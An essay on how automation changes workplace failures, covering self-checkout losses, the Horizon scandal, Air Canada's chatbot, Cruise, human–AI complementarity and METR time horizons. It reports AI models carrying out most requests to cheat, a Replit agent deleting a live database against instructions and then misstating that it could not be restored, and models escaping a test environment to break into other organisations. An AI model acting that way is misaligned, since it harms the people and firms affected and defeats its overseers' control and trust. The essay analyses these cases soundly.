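Machines do not commit misconduct, almost by definition, because misconduct requires a selfish motive. A robot forklift gains nothing from stealing a parcel. Harassment should also become rarer as staff numbers fall, because fewer people meet through work. If a warehouse goes from 100 employees to 50, the number of possible pairs falls by 75%, from 4,950 to 1,225, but actual contact probably falls by closer to half because most people deal with only a few colleagues.

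Theft is different, because the goods can still be stolen after a dishonest employee has gone. A cashier can let a friend's shopping through without scanning it. At a self-checkout, the system depends on transferring responsibility for accurate scanning to the customers, as Beck (2020) points out in *Controlling Self-scan Checkouts in Retailing*.

The criminologist Matt Hopkins studied 39 retailers with a combined turnover of €1 trillion. Losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after stores introduced self-checkouts, according to the University of Leicester. Stores with self-checkouts lost 33% more than stores without them, The Grocer reports. The 22% is probably the better guide to the machines' effect, since stores that install them may be busier or in areas with more theft. If the totals include theft by staff, as retailers' figures for missing stock usually do, any fall in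 cashiers' theft was smaller than the rise in other losses.

Some of the increase that The Grocer describes entirely as theft comes from awkward barcodes and confusing screens. Retailers in Hopkins' study attributed between 6% and 80% of self-checkout losses to theft. In an earlier survey by the industry group ECR Retail Loss, respondents put the malicious share at 48%. Customers fail to scan something in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50. Those who walk out without paying for anything are much rarer but cost €88 each, as much as 35 missed scans. When prompted on screen to check an item, more than 80% of customers correct the mistake, which suggests that many missed scans are accidents, though some thieves may also correct theirs when prompted.

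These losses are too small to threaten a supermarket. An older study, ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail*, estimated that a store with half its transactions at fixed self-checkouts would lose an extra 0.5% of sales, making its losses 75% higher than the average grocer's. This implies that the average grocer loses about 0.67% of sales. For a supermarket with annual sales of €20 million, a 22% rise in losses would cost about €29,000, roughly as much as one full-time cashier in western Europe. The shop may well save more than that in wages. However, staff who cannot tell theft from a mistake will sometimes accuse an honest customer.

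### Asking a machine to cheat

Managers can also use machines to do things they would hesitate to do themselves. The best evidence is *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 experiments. In the basic task, people saw ten die rolls and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would get 60.

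One group of people reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they instructed it.

| Who reported | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Report each roll | 95% |
| Machine following rules | State which number to report for each of the six outcomes | about 75% |
| Machine learning from examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | about 50% |
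| Machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to admit to themselves that they are lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can have the machine misreport without ever spelling out the lie. This explanation is incomplete, because honesty also fell by 20 points among people who had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

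The 15% may partly reflect the design of the dial. The dial had seven positions, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, people who set it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. Some people who chose a middle position may also have been unsure what it meant. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the dial's design cannot explain the whole difference. A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same.

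Most office workers would instruct an AI agent in ordinary language, as they would a colleague. When 390 people wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. Humans and machines differed in how often they complied. Three of the four language models tested carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, carried out 79%.

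The researchers repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which people had to declare their earnings and give 35% to the Red Cross. The models followed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, although they earned more by complying.

Employees who refuse dishonest orders are therefore a safeguard that is lost when machines replace them. If a manager gave ten orders to falsify invoices, then at the rates in these experiments human clerks would carry out two to four of them, and the models six to ten. The refused orders, like other failures that employees prevent, would not appear in any record. But a machine may keep a written copy of the manager's request, which makes the manager easier to catch.

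The gap may be narrower in a real office. The human agents were strangers doing a short task for small sums, and an employee who depends on a salary may find it harder to refuse an employer. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Compliance generally fell when the researchers added a reminder that dishonesty is wrong. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting that particular task, attached to each user's instructions, but an employer would have to write such a ban for every kind of fraud it could anticipate. A simpler precaution is to avoid giving models vague goals such as "maximise profit", which produced the most cheating.

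### The nearest human takes the blame

When a machine causes harm, people still look for someone to hold responsible, and may choose the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines it, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of an automated system at the expense of a person with limited control over it, who absorbs the blame when it fails.

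Her examples include the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generators, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber.

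The Arizona case also shows why the concept is hard to apply. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she had some control and did not use it. Blame is misplaced only to the extent that it exceeds a person's control, and people can reasonably disagree about how much control a bored supervisor has. Elish's cases show that the pattern occurs, but they do not show how often it occurs.

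### Horizon

A much larger case, at the British Post Office, involved no accident. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent contractors, had done their accounts on paper until then. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference, and prosecuted many of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone gave them reason to doubt it, and sub-postmasters had little access to the records that might have raised doubt.

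Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people between 1999 and 2015. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the public inquiry published its first volume in 2025, according to The Independent. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, he blamed "misplaced reliance" on the system.

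Relying on the software could lead investigators to mistake its errors for theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a network of 10,000 branches, ten sub-postmasters steal in a given year and the software wrongly reports a shortfall at another 100 branches. Only 10 of the 110 shortfalls, or 9%, are then thefts, but an investigator who assumes that the software is always right will treat all 110 as thefts. Each case looks plausible on its own, so only someone who compares them will suspect a common fault.

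Horizon fits Elish's concept closely, since the people nearest the machine took the blame and the machine's reputation survived for years. It is a more extreme case than Three Mile Island, where the operators had at least contributed to a real accident. Many sub-postmasters had done nothing wrong, and no money was missing. The software's errors looked like misconduct by the people using it. An employer that counted such cases would have concluded that its people were becoming less honest, and might have automated more as a result.

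Like other smouldering crises, this one eventually reached those in charge. In 2026 the Post Office's former general counsel faced referral to a disciplinary council, Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry says it has not yet published its findings on who was responsible because it must first let the people it criticises respond. The state owns the Post Office and pays the compensation, but a private company with the same liabilities might have become insolvent.

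### Air Canada's chatbot

A company has more trouble blaming an employee when a machine did the work. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

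In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline had to take reasonable care that everything on its website was accurate, whether it appeared on an ordinary page or in a chat. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

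The decision comes from a tribunal for small disputes, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and it applied an old rule about careless statements by sellers. It therefore does not settle who is responsible for AI, though it is often cited as if it did. It is still good evidence that existing law can deal with a simple case. There was no employee between the machine and the harm, so the nearest human was the customer, Moffatt. Air Canada tried to leave the loss with Moffatt by arguing that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Many customers would have given up over such a small sum.

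Moffatt also had a screenshot of what the chatbot had written, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal could quickly compare with the airline's policy. The sub-postmasters, by contrast, needed technical evidence held by the Post Office and Fujitsu to show that Horizon had miscalculated a branch's accounts. Whether the right party is blamed may depend more on who can see the machine's records than on how advanced the machine is.

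### Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had no driver to blame when one of its cars seriously injured a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car had struck her and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, and it then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

The next morning Cruise staff described the crash to the federal road-safety regulator without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon the company sent the regulator the video with a written report that left out the dragging. A further report, ten days after the crash, also left it out. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine,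 according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The regulator had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

The fines were trivial for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, but the company halted its operations when California took away its permit. The state's motor vehicle department cited both the danger of the cars and the company's misrepresentations, so it is impossible to tell whether an honest report would have let Cruise keep its permit. The dragging alone might have led to a suspension, but an honest company would have had a much better chance of getting its permit back, as airlines and car makers do when they correct a fault they have disclosed.

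The case counts against the view that automation removes crises of conduct. Replacing the driver removed the driver's possible misconduct, such as fleeing the scene, but Cruise's staff then concealed part of what had happened, which is similar misconduct. The case also fits poorly with Elish's theory. With no operator in the car, much of the blame went to managers and other staff who had decided what to tell the regulator, and those Cruise identified as responsible left the company. These people had real control over the report, so this was not a moral crumple zone.

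### Can an AI agent commit misconduct?

AI agents sometimes act against instructions, which Cruise's car and Air Canada's chatbot did not do. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the American company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that he could not restore the data, but he was able to do so. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones.

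An employer would suspect an employee who did this of misconduct and a cover-up. The agent's act resembles a violation in Reason's sense because it departed from an instruction, but the agent had nothing to gain. Its false statement about restoring the data may simply have been a wrong answer, which language models produce fairly often, rather than an attempt to hide something. Replit's designers had given the agent the power to delete live data and relied on a written instruction to stop it from doing so. That is a latent failure, and the company's remedy suggests that it saw the problem in much the same way.

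Whether an AI agent's act is called an error, a defect or misconduct matters because each label points to a different remedy. Employers retrain people who make errors, return defective products to the supplier, and dismiss employees for misconduct. Dismissing an AI agent does little, because another copy of the same model is likely to behave the same way. Calling the act a defect puts responsibility on people who can change the system, even if they cannot point to a faulty line of code. "Defect" seems the best label for deciding who pays, but an employer deciding how far to trust the agent can learn more from how companies guard against dishonest staff.

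Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly wrote in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, the term security staff use for employees who could do harm from within (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He argues that anyone with access to important systems can make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control, and does not claim that models are malicious. Companies already limit what powerful employees can reach and record what they do, and he wants them to do the same with models, using controls outside the model.

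Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, and he wants no model to check its own work. He adds that a company using a model remains responsible, whatever assurances the supplier gives. Microsoft sells security software and cloud services to companies that would follow this advice, but the advice fits the cases above fairly well. Limits on access would have protected Lemkin's database, though a person stopping the model would probably have acted too late. Records that nobody can alter, another of his principles, would have helped the sub-postmasters. His demand that companies promptly tell those affected about failures addresses what went wrong at Cruise.

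The comparison with employees is limited because fear of losing a job or going to prison deters many people from stealing, and a model faces neither penalty.

An agent can also harm organisations that never chose to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission asked both companies for information in October and is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

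If an employee of either company had broken into those systems, prosecutors could have charged that person. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission would instead ask whether the developers had assessed the risks properly, and it could fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. If the exemption holds, the organisations the agents attacked may have to sue for their losses themselves, as Moffatt did.

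## Complementarity: when people and machines together fail less

Dividing tasks well between people and machines can lead to fewer failures than either would have alone, but if the tasks are divided poorly, a person can make the results worse than if the machine had worked without help.

Two inputs are substitutes if improving one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. A robot forklift and a driver are substitutes for moving pallets, because a better robot leaves less for the driver to do. The robot and its technician are complements. If the robot moves 60 pallets an hour instead of 30, finishing a repair an hour sooner is worth twice as much to the warehouse.

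Whether a person and an AI system work well together depends on what the pair is compared with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it human augmentation when the pair does better than the person alone, and human–AI synergy when the pair does better than either alone. Suppose a clerk gets 80% of cases right, a program 95%, and the clerk using the program 90%. The program's supplier could truthfully advertise a gain of 10 points, but the office would get more cases right if the program worked alone.

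### When one bad step spoils the result

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch and killed its seven astronauts, because a rubber seal, an O-ring, had failed in one of its booster rockets. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of production after that seal. In the O-ring model, a product is good only if every task in making it goes well, so the qualities of the tasks multiply:

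$$Q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies the same rule to colleagues, modelling a firm's output as its workers' outputs multiplied together. One person's good work is then worth more if the others also work well. The economist David Autor extended the idea to machines in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. If automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps that people still do become more valuable.

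Suppose a clerk in a benefits office does five tasks for each claim: reading the form, checking the applicant's identity, finding the right rule, calculating the payment and judging whether the applicant qualifies for extra help because of hardship. The clerk gets each task right 95% of the time. Each task looks reliable on its own, but only 77.4% of claims are entirely right ($0.95^5$). Now suppose the office gives the first four tasks to a program that gets each of them right 99.9% of the time.

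| Arrangement | Quality of the hardship judgement | Share of claims fully right | Flawed claims per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk does all five tasks | 0.95 | 0.774 | 226 |
| Program does four, clerk as good as before | 0.95 | 0.946 | 54 |
| Program does four, clerk improves | 0.98 | 0.976 | 24 |
| Program does four, clerk gets worse | 0.80 | 0.797 | 203 |

The clerk's remaining task, judging hardship, has become more valuable. Before the change, a clerk who judged hardship correctly one percentage point more often would have got about 8 more claims per 1,000 right. Now the same improvement gets 10 more right, because errors in the other tasks spoil fewer of the claims that the clerk judged correctly.

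The model makes strong assumptions. It treats errors in different tasks as independent. If they all occurred in the same difficult claims, 95% of claims would be right from the start, and automation would have much less to improve. The model also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake later in the process, and it counts all flawed claims equally, however serious the flaws are.

### Focus and lack of practice

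The clerk could improve because the program has freed some time. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add this effect to Kremer's model and call it focus. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the remaining tasks, so automating one task changes how well the worker does the others.

Comparing people and machines one task at a time is therefore misleading. Suppose the program could also judge hardship, with a quality of 0.97. A clerk who has five tasks reaches 0.95, but a clerk who only judges hardship reaches 0.98. A manager who compared the program with the five-task clerk might automate this last task too, which would lower the share of correct claims from 97.6% to 96.6%.

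Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve gradually. Suppose a program can read forms and check identities with a quality of 0.94, slightly below the clerk's. Giving it one task lowers the share of correct claims from 77.4% to 76.6% if the time saved is too short to use. Giving it both raises the share to 80.6% if the clerk then has an uninterrupted morning for the other three tasks and reaches 0.97 on each. With these figures, the office should automate neither task until the program's quality passes 0.921, and then automate both at once.

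In Gans and Goldfarb's model, wages can rise under partial automation because the tasks left to people limit the quality of the whole. They conclude that common indices of a job's exposure to automation overstate the number of jobs at risk, because the indices add up the risk to each task as if the tasks were separate. This is a theoretical result, and it holds only while people still do at least one task that matters.

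Lack of practice, by contrast, lowers the quality of the hardship judgement. A clerk who no longer reads forms or works out payments may lose the knowledge of ordinary cases needed to spot unusual ones. If the quality of the judgement falls to 0.80, almost all the benefit of automation disappears. The break-even quality is $0.95^5 / 0.999^4$, or about 0.777, so the clerk's error rate on this task could rise from 5% to 22% before the office did worse than it had by hand.

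That margin is wide only because the program is so good. If it did its four tasks at a quality of 0.96, the break-even point would be 0.911, and a rise in the clerk's error rate from 5% to 9% would cancel the gain. A machine that is barely better than a person therefore leaves little room for loss of skill.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often people do the remaining task and where they learned it. The clerk judges hardship in every claim and so gets plenty of practice at it, whereas a pilot who takes over once in several years gets almost none. New recruits are a greater worry than the present clerk, because they will never have processed ordinary claims by hand.

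The employer also has to leave the freed time with the worker. If all five tasks took equally long, the office could save on salaries by dismissing four in five clerks and having the rest judge hardship at the old speed. The remaining clerks would have no more time for each claim, so there would be no reason to expect focus. Amazon used much of the walking time that its robots saved to have people handle more items. An employer can use an hour saved by automation either to cut costs or to improve the work.

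Passing work back and forth also causes errors. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps in an unbroken chain. They show that giving each step to the person or AI that is relatively better at it can then be a mistake. Suppose the hardship judgement comes in the middle of the process, and 2% of claims lose some information each time they pass between the program and the clerk. If the clerk makes the judgement with 98% accuracy, 93.7% of claims come out right. If the program makes it with 95% accuracy, there are no handovers and 94.6% come out right.

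### Experiments with people and AI

Experiments suggest that people and AI working together often fail to outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Researchers usually regard 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, the pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.23.

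The result depended heavily on who was better alone. The pairs beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it outperformed people. Two of the tasks in the analysis can be compared closely because the researchers used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
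| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its errors that the person corrects and $s$ the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Together they are right in a share $a(1-s) + (1-a)r$ of cases, which beats the AI alone only if

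$$(1-a)\,r > a\,s$$

To improve on an AI that is right 73% of the time, a person must correct its errors at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they overturn its right answers. People did much better than that in the bird task. The AI alone got 27 of every 100 pictures wrong, and the pair scored 17 points higher, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the required ratio would be 99, and a person who corrected half of its errors would have to overturn fewer than about one right answer in 200.

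This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If correcting one of the AI's errors prevents 100 times as much harm as spoiling a right answer causes, the person in the last example is useful as long as they correct errors about as often as they spoil right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping people who prevent rare but very harmful errors even if they lower the average accuracy. This only helps if they catch those errors, and people are poor at watching for things that almost never happen.

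The way people and AI shared the work may also explain some of the losses. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so both did the whole task and the person could overrule the AI on any part of it. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small gain over the better of the two working alone, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its suggestion, made no clear difference.

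Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, which chose among fixed options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, across 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, and it falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

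In the newer experiments, pairs did better when people and AI divided the work. This supports the idea that the usual arrangement, with a person checking everything, is part of the problem. But it is only a correlation, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents also did nearly all of the review. In samples of 30 papers, a second AI system agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% after full reading, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes among the extracted figures.

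The update covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many of them must have used models well behind the current ones. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, used more recent models in a small pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. People worked faster with the better model, but comparing the two groups cannot show how much the person still contributes.

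People and machines can fail less together when they make different mistakes. Researchers at the Max Planck Society analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases and found that mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because their errors differed systematically (*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*). If a doctor misses 20% of cases of a disease and a program misses 10%, only 2% of cases are missed by both when their errors are independent. If the doctor also misses every case the program misses, 10% are missed by both, and the doctor adds nothing to detection. Written cases leave out much of a real consultation, though, including patients who forget to mention a symptom.

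### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The 105,934 women were randomly assigned to this method or the usual double reading.

The main outcome was interval cancer, a cancer that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show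 only that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did so.

Earlier results from the trial also showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The trial cannot establish the claim in that article's title. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), but they present this difference as descriptive, not as a tested result.

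Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and false alarms were equally rare. The percentages imply that doctors found about 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, while only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 would presumably have appeared later, and finding them early may have helped. Others might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

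MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as radiologists without it, with far less work. It did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. Unlike in most of the laboratory experiments, the AI was used to choose which images a second radiologist would read. This probably helped, because radiologists spent more of their time on the images most likely to show cancer, much as the clerk is left with the difficult part of each claim.

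### Robots in Japanese care homes

Care homes in Japan are short of staff, a problem that employers often hope to solve with robots. The work is heavy and poorly paid. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the minimum wage averaged 902, and one in seven of those who quit gave back pain as a reason. The government has supported robots that help lift residents, help them walk, or monitor them in bed and call staff.

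*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) uses surveys of homes from 2020 and 2022. Homes that adopted more robots employed more staff and kept them longer. According to the team's brief for the Cato Institute, doubling the number of monitoring robots from an average of 7.7 per home was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Staff also spent more of their effort on what the researchers call "human touch" tasks.

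The quality of care improved too. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying in one position for too long. Staff sometimes restrain residents because nobody is free to watch them, so a robot that raises the alarm when someone leaves their bed could plausibly reduce the need. Staff who do less lifting and checking also have more time to turn residents over, which would be an example of what Gans and Goldfarb call focus.

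Robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. They may have shifted harm from staff, who strain their backs lifting people, to residents, but there are other possible explanations. Residents who walk with a robot's help might otherwise have spent the day in a chair, where falls are rare, so falls could have increased even if the risk per hour of walking stayed the same or fell. Homes may also buy these robots because many of their residents are unsteady. Some residents might accept the risk of falling in return for being able to walk.

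All these results are associations, and well-run homes may buy more robots. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using subsidies as an instrument to estimate how robots affect staffing. From 2015, some Japanese prefectures (regional governments) paid half the price of a care robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). The number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise should affect how many its homes bought but have little to do with how well any one home was run.

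With this method, robots also appeared to make it easier to keep staff and to increase the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, among about 860 homes in 2017. Prefectures with and without subsidies had looked similar beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible. But the subsidies came from a fund for improving care in general, so other help that the same prefectures gave to homes may explain part of the effect. The findings on restraints, ulcers and falls have weaker support.

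Japanese homes also had little opportunity to replace workers with robots. The law requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and the government sets prices, so homes compete through location and quality. Homes for long-term residents were about 97% full, and care had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole. A manager in this position is likely to use robots to retain existing staff. In a country without a minimum staffing rule, the same robots might lead to dismissals, and residents might then get less human attention instead of more.

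### Do firms automate too much or too little?

Economists disagree about whether employers, left to themselves, find the right division of work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that firms automate too much. They are especially critical of "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers they replace. Self-checkouts and automated telephone menus are common examples. The workers lose their jobs or take lower pay, and the technology adds very little output that could create work elsewhere.

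One reason they give is that governments often tax wages more heavily than machines. Suppose a worker costs a firm €100 a day, including €25 in tax, and an untaxed machine does the same work for €90. The firm saves €10 by automating. But the tax only moves money from the firm to the government, so if the worker's time is worth €75, society spends €90 to save €75, and everyone other than the firm loses a total of €25.

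The argument fits the O-ring example well. A program with a quality of 0.96 is only slightly better than a clerk at 0.95, so a small loss of skill in the remaining task cancels the benefit. So-so machines may therefore cause new failures, such as missed scans at self-checkouts, without removing enough old ones to make up for them. The argument doesn't apply to welding robots in developing countries or cockpit computers, which have improved quality or safety far too much to count as so-so.

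People who believe firms keep too many workers start from the experiments in which pairs did worse than AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that when a decision can be checked and AI is already better at it, people have repeatedly made the results worse unless someone deliberately designed the cooperation to prevent this. As machines improve, the person also causes a growing share of the remaining failures. In the benefits office, if the program does each of its four tasks correctly 99.9% of the time and the clerk judges hardship no better than before, about nine in ten flawed claims involve a mistake by the clerk. A program that judged hardship correctly 99% of the time would then cut flawed claims from 54 per 1,000 to 14.

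In the O-ring model, the multiplication that makes a good clerk more valuable also makes a poor one more harmful, so the model gives no general reason to prefer people or machines. The choice depends on whether the person is better than the machine at the remaining tasks, after allowing for focus and lack of practice. Keeping people can be worthwhile even if they are less accurate on average, provided they make different errors from the machine and the process takes advantage of this, as in the Max Planck study.

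Showing that the machine is stronger is also harder than the second argument suggests. Experimenters know which hotel reviews are fake, but a benefits office may never find out which hardship decisions were right, because applicants who were wrongly refused help may give up. An employer who removes the clerk because the program scores better on checkable cases assumes that it also does better on the rest.

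The two sides are mostly discussing machines at different stages. Acemoglu and Restrepo's criticism applies to a machine that is slightly better than a worker, while the case for removing people applies to one that is much better. A single task can pass through both stages, so an employer who automates it a few years too early may be right in the end. The harm from automating too early depends partly on how quickly machines improve.

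### How long does a division of work stay right?

METR measures AI progress by time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI agent has a two-hour horizon if it would succeed half the time at tasks that take such people two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was around one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

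At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Suppose a software firm gives two-hour tasks to an AI agent and keeps two-day tasks (16 working hours) for its staff. After three doublings, which take about 11 months, the latest agent would do the two-day tasks as well as the old one did the two-hour tasks. The firm would have to reconsider this division of work every year, and a study of how well it worked could be out of date before publication.

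A 50% success rate is much too low for a step that can spoil the whole product. METR estimates horizons by fitting a logistic curve to how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent's horizon for 80% success were a fifth of its horizon for 50%, the curve would put its 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that is about 8 minutes. Reaching 99% success on 27-hour tasks would take nearly eight more doublings of the horizon, or 28 months. This is only a rough guide, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the present tasks can't measure the 99% horizon accurately, though METR expects it to follow a similar trend.

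The trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is a little over four months of progress, so an error of that size would matter less to an employer than whether the tasks resemble its own work.

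The tasks METR uses to test AI models have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and the people whose times set the human benchmark knew as little about the background as a new employee would. METR therefore says that even a time horizon of eight hours does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models are also improving at this kind of work, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for the latest.

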